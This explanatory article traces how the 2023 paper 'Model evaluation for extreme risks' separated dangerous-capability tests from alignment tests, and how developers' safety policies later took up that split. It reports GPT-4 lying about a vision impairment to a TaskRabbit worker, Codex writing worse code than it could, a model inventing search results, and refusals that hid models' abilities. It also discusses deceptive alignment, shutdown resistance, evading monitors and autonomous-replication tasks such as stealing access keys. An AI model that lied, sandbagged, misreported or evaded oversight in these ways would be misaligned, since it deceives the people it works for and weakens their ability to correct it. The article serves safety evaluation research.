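# How "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) separated dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations

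## Where did the idea of two kinds of evaluation come from?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, is about testing AI models for the potential to cause harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, all leading AI developers. The rest came from universities, policy institutes and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Developers already ran model evaluations, which are empirical tests of a model's properties, for things like bias and truthfulness. Shevlane and colleagues asked them to also run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity, or tendency, to use its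 abilities in that way.

A locksmith can open most of the front doors in a town, but whether the locksmith burgles houses takes different evidence to establish. Anyone can test the skill by handing over a lock and a set of picks. Testing honesty requires finding out what the locksmith does when nobody is watching, and an inspection reveals little about that. The skill could lead to harm if a burglar hired the locksmith or if the locksmith took up burglary alone. With AI models, the first case corresponds to misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with a model, and the second to misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

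Both kinds of evaluation can mislead. A capability evaluation can underrate a model if it doesn't draw out the model's full ability, so testers put much of their effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most that a model can do. One method is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task or behaviour. It matters because, as Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluations team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), developers train models to refuse some requests or to say that they cannot carry them out, whether or not they can. An alignment evaluation can mislead because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing or training because it can tell that people are watching.

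### An earlier version, in a paper about code

OpenAI researchers had made a similar distinction two years earlier. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a language model fine-tuned on public code. When given code with small mistakes, Codex tended to continue with worse code than it was able to write. Chen and colleagues classed this as misalignment. They informally defined a system as misaligned if it is "capable" of a task people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it, and as just incompetent if it lacks the ability.

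Their fuller definition does not refer to a model choosing. A model is capable of a task if prompting, modest fine-tuning or a similar technique can draw out an existing ability to do it, or if the model succeeds at another task that requires that ability. The model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

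To test for this, the researchers took 158 short programming problems and put three solved examples in front of each, either all correct or all with a subtle bug. Codex did worse after the buggy examples. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an explicit instruction to write correct code reduced it only slightly. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune Codex to recognise that instruction, and their conclusion depends on the assumption that doing so would be easy. The bugs might also have confused the model, but they thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex's training code was full of similar mistakes.

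This reasoning is a fair forerunner of the 2023 division. The researchers defined capability by what elicitation can bring out, treated failure to use a capability as a separate finding, and called their tests "alignment evaluations". But they were testing a desirable capability, and needed to establish that Codex could write good code in order to show that it was writing worse code than it could. In the 2023 paper, the capability is itself the source of danger. Chen and colleagues examined dangerous abilities elsewhere in the same work, and found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write components for them, such as code that encrypts the files in a directory. They did not treat those checks and the alignment tests as two parts of one assessment.

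### Capabilities first, alignment later

Barnes was one of many co-authors on the Codex paper, and by 2022 was running an evaluations project at ARC. Barnes's *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (2022), published that July, offered contractors $50 an hour to probe how close models were to being able to seek power. As in a text-based game, the contractor simulated the world around a model while the model tried to gain money and copy itself. Contractors also looked for steps needed to gain power that current models could not complete under any prompting, then debated whether a model might get past them after all.

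By September 2022 the team, which took the name ARC Evals and later became METR, was building "capability evaluations (and in the future, alignment evaluations)". It wanted measures that AI companies could base commitments on. Its example was a promise that a company whose model reaches a set level of capability will not train a larger one until it has reached a set level of alignment. This rule linked the two measurements in a way the Codex paper had not, because the capability result determined when the company had to meet the alignment requirement.

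Only the capability half existed, however, and early in 2023 Barnes explained why. The team had been trying to get text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models, to take steps towards gaining power. The model failed because it lacked the ability, not because it refused. In one trial, it was asked to improve the program that connected it to a server. It broke the job into reasonable parts and searched a file for the relevant lines. When the search found nothing, it invented a summary of the results. It also tended to delete the files it was running on. Since the model's inability was the only reason to be confident that it was safe, measuring its willingness would have added nothing to the safety case.

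Barnes expected this to change once a model could do something dangerous but did not do it. Testers would then have to ask whether they had covered enough circumstances, and whether the model was holding back only until it had a better opportunity. Until then, Barnes suggested the easier question of whether the model had the abilities that deceptive alignment would require, such as planning several steps ahead before it answers a test. This turns part of the alignment problem into a capability problem, at least for weaker models.

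The two kinds of evaluation were harder to separate in practice than in the plan. A model that does not complete a task may be refusing or unable to do it, and Barnes acknowledged in June 2023 that the team's tests were in a sense tests of both. The team could treat them as capability tests because refusals were easy to get around.

### What ARC tested on GPT-4 and Claude

ARC chose to measure autonomous replication, which means continuing to run on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies. ARC Evals described the procedure on its early home page. Testers give the model a task and explain its tools, and the model outputs an action, such as a command to run on the server. A program carries out the action and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. If an action could do real harm, the testers simulate the outcome. For example, an email to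 a target goes to a researcher, who replies in the target's place.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 and reported the outcome in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The tasks included:

- carrying out a phishing attack (a fraudulent message designed to extract passwords or money) on a particular person
- installing a freely available language model on another server
- drawing up a sensible overall plan and spotting the weak points in the model's own situation
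- hiding traces of activity on the server
- hiring people for simple jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web at the time, so a person carried out its browsing commands by hand. The testers sometimes had the model generate several options and picked the best one, or corrected facts it had made up. Barnes described these interventions as partly a stand-in for fine-tuning, which ARC could not do. They were meant to show how the model might perform without its more fixable faults.

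ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, but one exchange from the testing drew more attention than that result. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and its reasoning included "I should not reveal that I am a robot." The model then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

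The testers came up with the idea of recruiting a human. Their prompt, part of which ARC Evals published, told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and gave it the task of hiring somebody. But GPT-4 wrote the false excuse itself, so the episode is good evidence that it could produce a convincing lie in pursuit of a goal that people had given it. A single exchange is very weak evidence about GPT-4's inclinations, such as how often it would lie in this way or what it would do without that goal.

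The negative result also had limits, which OpenAI listed. ARC could not fine-tune the model and had only an early version of it. The version OpenAI released could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need the released version and the ability to fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge that model. When ARC later tested the released version, the model completed three more tasks than the early version had.

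ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude before its wider release. On the ARC Evals home page, the group gave only a general conclusion that even the most capable public models did not seem able to take fairly basic steps towards autonomous replication, and added that the tests were not yet robust. In June 2023 Barnes gave a more worrying account, saying that current models could already do a number of the basic components of making money, getting resources and copying themselves to a server.

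ARC Evals regarded "this model can't autonomously replicate" as a simple example of a safety argument that outsiders could check by experiment. Once a model could replicate autonomously, its developer would need a different argument. The developer could, for example, point to tight restrictions on what the model could do and strong security against theft, or demonstrate that the model was aligned, although nobody yet had an adequate test for alignment.

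### Why behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2023 that ARC's methods might never produce such a test. Hubinger thought the replication tests were a good way to assess capabilities, but objected to extending them to alignment because of how training works.

Training adjusts a model to improve its score on some task. If a model is hiding an ability to write malicious code and testers fine-tune it on that kind of code, holding back lowers its score, so each adjustment makes it show more of the ability. To resist, the model would have to interfere with its own training, which Hubinger thought would take quite advanced skills. But a model that fakes good conduct scores just as well as one whose good conduct is genuine, so training does not correct the faking. Barnes had made the point about hidden abilities a little earlier, as a reason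 to trust capability results that come after thorough fine-tuning.

Hubinger also argued that evaluating a model's safety could be harder than producing a safe model, because checking a finished model for deception means outwitting a capable adversary, while preventing deception from arising during training may not. He concluded that if policy treated models that passed a behavioural test as safe, companies would have little reason to make sure their models were not deceptive.

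Hubinger proposed evaluating instead whether the developer could explain what sort of model it had produced and why training had produced it. The required level of understanding would rise with the model's measured capabilities. This kept the conditional form of ARC's plan but replaced its alignment evaluation with a test of the developer's understanding. Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to prove such understanding and that existing techniques all fell short. Behavioural tests would still have a role, for example in catching the first deceptively aligned model so that researchers could study it. Chen and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2021, when they called for tools to look inside models in case inputs and outputs alone could not show whether a model was aligned.

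### From ARC to the 2023 paper

Several people had ties to both this work and the May 2023 paper. Paul Christiano, who headed ARC and to whom Barnes reported, co-wrote the paper. So did Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, who had left an enthusiastic comment under Barnes's call for contractors. Shevlane and colleagues thank Barnes and Hubinger for comments and discussions. They also thank the participants in two February 2023 events, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Jade Leung of OpenAI, another co-author, organised the workshop with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux.

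These links make it very likely that ARC's plan influenced the paper, but they do not show who proposed the division or who shaped which passage. For instance, when Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model might behave well only during evaluation, they cite a 2022 paper by Ngo and colleagues, not Hubinger. ARC's experiments are easier to trace, because Shevlane and colleagues present the replication tests as early work on evaluations for extreme risk and use the messages to the TaskRabbit worker as an example of how a test can itself expose outsiders to harm.

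## How did the paper separate the two kinds, and how mature did it say each was?

Shevlane and colleagues separated the two kinds of evaluation by distinguishing a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. Extreme harm includes large numbers of deaths, huge financial losses, and severe disruption to the social and political order, such as a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public debate, or a widespread loss of power by governments and the public. They gave no figures for these social and political harms, which are much harder to measure than deaths.

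"Model evaluation for extreme risks" covered only misuse and misalignment. It left out structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about these risks. It also left out the risk that a model does an important job badly, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness cover most of that risk. Chen and colleagues had made a similar distinction between misalignment and incompetence in their work on Codex.

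### The nine dangerous capabilities

The paper gives a non-exhaustive list of nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation.

Cyber-offence includes finding weaknesses in software or hardware, writing code to exploit them, and avoiding detection once inside a network. A coding assistant that can insert subtle bugs for someone to exploit later would also have this capability. Weapons acquisition means gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones. Giving usable instructions for assembling a biological weapon would be enough. Self-proliferation is close to the autonomous replication that ARC tested, but also includes breaking out of the computer system the model runs on and operating many other AI systems. Situational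 awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used.

Most of the nine capabilities are useful for attacking or influencing people, while situational awareness would mainly help a misaligned model evade human oversight. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though these could contribute to either kind of harm.

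"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicts that the riskiest situations will involve several dangerous capabilities at once. A model doesn't need to have all of them, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply what is missing. GPT-4's request for help with a CAPTCHA is a small example. Testing a model on its own can therefore underestimate the danger, so the paper recommends testing models both with and without the tools and other systems that developers connect to them. Shevlane (2023) explained in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* that dangerous capabilities also have to be directed towards harm, by a person misusing the model, a failure of the model's alignment, or both.

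### What alignment evaluations should look for

Shevlane and colleagues listed five behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for. They wanted developers to find out whether a model:

- pursues long-term, real-world goals that differ from those its developer or user gave it
- seeks power
- resists shutdown
- will collude with other AI systems against human interests if something induces it to
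- resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities.

Of the behaviours listed, only resistance to malicious users is desirable. The list is much less detailed than the list of capabilities, which gives examples of what a model could do with each one. A tester could turn those examples into tasks, but the behaviours come only with references to earlier research.

### Why the capability result matters first

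The paper links the two kinds of evaluation with a rule of thumb. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities are enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. In Shevlane's plainer version, the developer would have to demonstrate "an unusually high standard of safety".

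Shevlane and colleagues did not work through the possible combinations of results, but their rule and their advice on training and deployment imply roughly the following.

| Could its capabilities suffice for extreme harm? | Alignment results | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Good | The model is not highly dangerous under the rule. Testers should check again if it gains new tools or further training. |
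| No | Poor | The model is still not highly dangerous under the rule, but the result is an early warning about stronger models trained in the same way. |
| Yes | Good | The model is highly dangerous. The developer can deploy it only with very strong controls, and only if the alignment evidence is very strong too. |
| Yes | Poor | The developer should not deploy the model as planned, and may need to delay or pause training. Even a restricted release could pose an extreme risk. |

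Suppose a model resists shutdown in tests but has none of the listed capabilities, such as writing a working cyberattack. Its developer has a problem to study, but the model lacks the means to cause a catastrophe. If a later version also resists shutdown and could disable a country's power grid, the same alignment result becomes a reason not to release it. Similarly, passing a modest set of alignment tests may be enough for a weak model, which could do little harm even if the tests missed a problem, but not for a model that could cause extreme harm.

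The capability result therefore determines how much alignment evidence a developer needs. Good alignment results can help justify releasing a highly dangerous model, but they don't change its classification. One reason for this rule is that people can misuse a model that has no harmful inclination. The drawback is that if testers wrongly conclude that a model is weak, the rule gives the developer no reason to look for strong evidence of alignment.

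### Where the line blurs

The paper lists deception as a capability because a model needs skill to construct believable false statements, predict how a lie will affect somebody and keep track of what to withhold. Whether a model tends to deceive people is an alignment question. Situational awareness is also a capability, but it matters mainly for the alignment tests. A model that can't tell a test from ordinary use can't save its bad behaviour for ordinary use, so finding that a model lacks this ability makes its good behaviour in tests more convincing.

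Shevlane and colleagues counted a model's refusal to help a malicious user as part of its alignment, so both kinds of evaluation bear on misuse. Capability evaluations measure what a malicious user could get from the model, and alignment evaluations measure how readily the model would provide it.

Both kinds of evaluation cover agency, meaning how far a system pursues goals. Shevlane and colleagues treated the ability to pursue goals effectively as partly a capability. Alignment evaluations would test whether a model is more goal-directed than its developer intended, for instance because a chatbot has learned the goal of manipulating its users, and whether it resists a user who tries to build it into an autonomous system with harmful goals.

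One of the paper's examples of a capability test shows how a single score can mix the two properties. Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Mary Phuong, another co-author, led the project. OpenAI later adapted the game for its o1 models, according to TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a web page that tracks models' scores. In OpenAI's version, another AI model takes the person's place.

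*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) tested 15 models on a version of the game and eight other automated persuasion tests. A model won the game if its partner said the secret word first and then couldn't identify it. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play any of its 50 games, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. But it came first or second in four of the five tests of honest, rational persuasion, so its score of zero is very weak evidence that it can't manipulate.

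In another of the tests, models were told to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the AI model reading the paragraph 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Because the readers were AI models, the figures may not apply to people. They do show how a test of ability can give a low score to a capable model that declines the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommended reporting refusals separately from success.

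The 2023 paper had already suggested reducing this problem by using prompting and fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities, and by testing models throughout development. Shevlane and colleagues warned that testers would probably learn little about the underlying model from a finished one, especially one with safety training. Developers can follow this advice more easily than outside researchers, who often have access only to the finished model.

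*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it influences people. The researchers studied Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people, about a third of whom read information cards instead of talking to the model. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive people in others. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. On that topic, the model influenced people more than the cards did on several measures under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two. In conversations about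 finance and health, the instructions to manipulate made the model more influential on some measures. The researchers concluded that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how much it influences people. The 8.8% is not a pure measure of the model's inclination to manipulate, because the researchers had given it a hidden goal.

### Why alignment evaluations were further behind

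Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the "most challenging" to build, though they did not formally rank the maturity of the two kinds. The early work they described all concerned capabilities. It included "Make-me-say" and ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI and outside testers had also tested GPT-4's cybersecurity skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. The paper cited research on model behaviour when it discussed how to build alignment evaluations, but presented nothing comparable as an early alignment evaluation for extreme risk.

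They hoped that developers would eventually be able to conclude with high confidence that even a very capable model was not dangerously misaligned. This requires evidence that the model will behave well in a wide range of situations, including ones nobody has thought to test. No single instance of good behaviour can provide that evidence, whereas one successful cyberattack in a test is enough to show that a model can carry one out. The difference is smaller when a capability test finds nothing, because testers then have to argue that no other method would have brought out the ability. They can still use fine-tuning to try to bring it out, but Hubinger pointed out that fine-tuning is much less useful for exposing faked good behaviour.

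The paper gives the example of a model that, when asked, says it does not object to being shut down. For this example, Shevlane and colleagues cited two 2022 papers led by the AI researcher Ethan Perez, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* and *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They regarded such an answer as alignment in a narrow sense. It is no evidence of what the model would do if it had a genuine, or more convincing, opportunity to preserve itself or gain influence.

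Later research supports this caution. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, on behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with what the models did. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same information did just as well, at 0.28. The models' answers seemed to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants rather than special knowledge of themselves. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

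*AgentHabit* (2026) found slightly better results. It asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about how they typically behave in everyday tasks, and the answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked at each model separately and found that, for several traits, a model generally showed less of the behaviour described by the statements on which it rated itself higher. Asking a model what it would do is easy and may be informative for some behaviours, but it can't provide the high confidence that Shevlane and colleagues wanted.

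### The proposed remedies

Shevlane and colleagues proposed three ways to cover more situations. The most straightforward is breadth, or testing behaviour in as wide a range of settings as possible, perhaps with AI systems writing many of the tests. The second is targeting, or focusing on settings that are especially likely to expose a failure. Testers can use honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, or search mathematically for inputs that produce bad behaviour. The third is a better scientific understanding of generalisation, meaning how and why behaviour in one setting does or doesn't carry over to another, since nobody can foresee or simulate every situation.

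All three rely largely on observing behaviour, and a model that recognises a honeypot can behave well in it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore also recommended mechanistic analysis, which studies the numbers inside a model to understand how it produces its outputs. Researchers might one day use it to check whether a model's goals are the intended ones, or to detect when its outputs misrepresent the information it holds. In 2023, developers did not yet have working tests of this kind to apply before a release.

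If a developer trains a model to pass an evaluation, a pass is no longer good evidence of safety. This could happen by accident, when test questions published online end up in the training data, or deliberately, as when Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some evaluations private. But they also recognised that their advice to avoid training models that fail evaluations could, over time, favour training methods that produce deceptively aligned models.

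### Doubts about capability tests and outside audits

Capability evaluations were more developed, but Shevlane and colleagues did not consider them reliable enough to be conclusive either. A model can have abilities that nobody has discovered. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, could greatly improve its performance. Even a careful tester would probably have underestimated its abilities before then.

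Forecasting is also difficult. The paper advises developers to test smaller models before training a large one, to predict what the large one will be able to do. But some abilities emerge only at greater scale, and performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow and then improves again, so tests on small models may not reveal what a large one can do. Testers also can't anticipate every route to extreme harm, or know what a model could do with tools that don't exist yet. For these reasons, Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to continue after a model's release.

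The system of outside checks was immature for both kinds of evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues wanted a wide range of independent auditors covering different risks, but described the existing system as "under-developed". They also thought outsiders could not replace a developer's own testers, who know more about the model's design and have deeper access to it. ARC's limited access to GPT-4, for example, meant it could not fine-tune the model. Shevlane and colleagues also worried that people would trust evaluation results too much and release risky models with a false sense of security. Shevlane wrote that "much more progress – both technical and institutional – is needed".

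### What developers could tell one another

The two kinds of result also differ in how safely companies can share them. A dangerous capability result often indicates how capable a model is overall, so a competitor can learn from it that a better product is coming. The competitor might then rush its own release or cut back on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could rely more on alignment results when reporting to one another.

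"Model evaluation for extreme risks" sketched a possible reporting policy. Developers would promptly report unexpected or important alignment problems but outline how they trained the model only in general terms, unless a particular class of training methods was causing the problem and others needed the details. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed certain thresholds, set high enough to avoid giving away much, and would wait until deployment to share more.

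This would rely most on the evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues expected to be hardest to build. A warning about a specific failure can still be useful when nobody can show that a model is free of failures, which makes this less of a problem. But under their rule of thumb, the seriousness of an alignment problem depends on what the model can do. A company that learned only that a competitor's model resisted shutdown would not know whether this was an emergency, so the policy still needs the capability thresholds.

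## How did the division pass into company policies and government rules?

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation results to guide decisions about whether to train a model, how to release it, how well to protect it from theft and what to tell outsiders. Companies could build these decisions into their policies, and governments into regulation. In a mature system, a developer might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator before starting a risky training run. Developers adopted rules based on dangerous capabilities within months of the paper's publication. Rules that called for evidence of alignment took longer, and the early ones mostly concerned models that didn't exist yet.

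### Dangerous capabilities and controllability

Two months after the paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting requirements and possibly licences for frontier AI models, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends.

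Controllability, as Anderljung and colleagues use the term, is broader than alignment in the May 2023 paper. It includes whether a model makes up facts, which is closer to the incompetence that Shevlane and colleagues left out. It also includes whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it can deceive its evaluators and escape oversight, which partly depends on its capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues expected controllability to be harder to evaluate than dangerous capabilities, and wanted the amount of testing to depend on how capable the model was.

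Anderljung and colleagues also sketched four levels of risk, with responses ranging from release without extra restrictions to withholding the model and perhaps deleting it. Their example for the lowest level was a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology, and for the highest, an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture. Although they asked for evidence about both capabilities and controllability, their four examples differed in what the models could do, and in none of them did a controllability result change the level.

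### Anthropic's first policy

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was an early frontier safety policy, a company's published rules for testing its most advanced models and acting on the results. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More capable models would need stricter safety and security measures. If the measures for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would pause training or delay release. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

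Anthropic defined evaluations as "tests that are designed to detect dangerous capabilities". A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. To test for replication, Anthropic listed five provisional tasks, each taking a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys, and another was to write a program that spreads an AI agent across poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

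Anthropic based ASL-3 on "the model's underlying knowledge and abilities", so a model's unwillingness to do these things did not count in its favour. Testers were told to train the model beforehand to be as helpful as possible, so that it would not refuse. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could probably remove its safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. This is a strict version of the May 2023 paper's rule of thumb that developers should assume misuse when they judge how dangerous a model is.

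Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from it with its safety training and misuse detection in place. Shevlane and colleagues had counted a model's refusal to give such help as part of alignment, so Anthropic adopted one part of alignment testing from the start, though it treated the test as a check on safeguards. It required no comparable test of whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown of its own accord.

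Anthropic left the question of alignment for ASL-4, a safety level it described only as an early guess. A model at that level might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world, or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic thought it would then need an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe. This would require progress in alignment training, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). As in ARC's 2022 plan, a capability result would determine when the company needed strong evidence of alignment.

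### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and would release the model only if the ratings with safeguards were medium or lower. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could lower only the second set of ratings, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, separated a model's abilities from its willingness to use them for a malicious user.

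In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and narrowed the main areas to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. It also set out several ways to argue that a highly capable model would not cause severe harm through misalignment. The company could present evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it reliably followed human values and instructions, but it could also argue, for example, that the model was unable to act autonomously or that people and monitoring systems would catch it if it misbehaved.

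At Google DeepMind, Mary Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* in March 2024. Phuong and co-authors Shevlane, Farquhar and Dafoe had also worked on the May 2023 paper. The team tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs. In May 2024, the company published its Frontier Safety Framework, which set capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

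DeepMind added deceptive alignment to the framework in February 2025, but addressed it by setting thresholds for another capability, instrumental reasoning. This is a model's ability to work out what would help it achieve a goal, including how to undermine human control without being noticed. If a model can't do this well, its inclination to deceive people matters less. Barnes had suggested a similar approach in 2023. For models that reach the lower threshold, DeepMind proposed automatic monitoring of their written reasoning.

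### How Anthropic came to require alignment evidence

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy, replacing the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. It also stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic also admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underrated its models. Even dangerous capability evaluations, the better-developed of the two kinds, were weaker in practice than the original policy had implied.

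Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May that year, called for alignment evidence once a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The explanation would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring.

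That rule depended on knowing when a model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic made its case about misalignment before it had confirmed the capability that was supposed to require that case, because its capability evidence was no longer clear enough to rely on.

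Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company must publish risk reports every three to six months. Each report must include "capability and alignment evaluations" and their results for every model it covers. Anthropic no longer waits for a model to cross a capability threshold before it reports on alignment.

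Thresholds still affect how strong the safety argument should be. A model reaches one of them, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, when people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. Anthropic expects models used within AI companies to reach this threshold first, where they could interfere with the training and testing of their successors.

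A developer should then make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first this argument can be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the models are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence:

- limits on the models' access, and human review of the code they write
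- tests showing that the models can't commit serious sabotage unnoticed
- monitoring of how the models behave inside the company
- evidence that the models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

Anthropic recommends a higher standard once models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. By then they may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and a misaligned model could manipulate the results.

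These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them on its own. It plans to report its models' capabilities and propensities and to carry out systematic alignment assessments. In 2023 it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind, but by 2026 it promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic now collects much more evidence about alignment, but a bad result is less certain to lead to a pause or delay.

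### Anthropic's policy in use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence about capabilities with evidence about alignment. Its argument about misalignment starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across many situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic also expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, partly because it thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

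Anthropic supports its claim about undetected misalignment with an alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how it trained the models in question. This analysis is close to Hubinger's proposal that developers should have to explain why training produced the model it did, and it makes the argument less dependent on behavioural tests. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either could weaken several parts of the argument at once.

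Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a September report on the model's testing, also shows the division. Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. It separately judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, and referred to the August report for its reasons. To test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide its ability. In other tests, where the model worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested.

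Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed remains difficult. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research. The threshold can be met if Anthropic either observes AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or expects it to do so, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of the August report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97.

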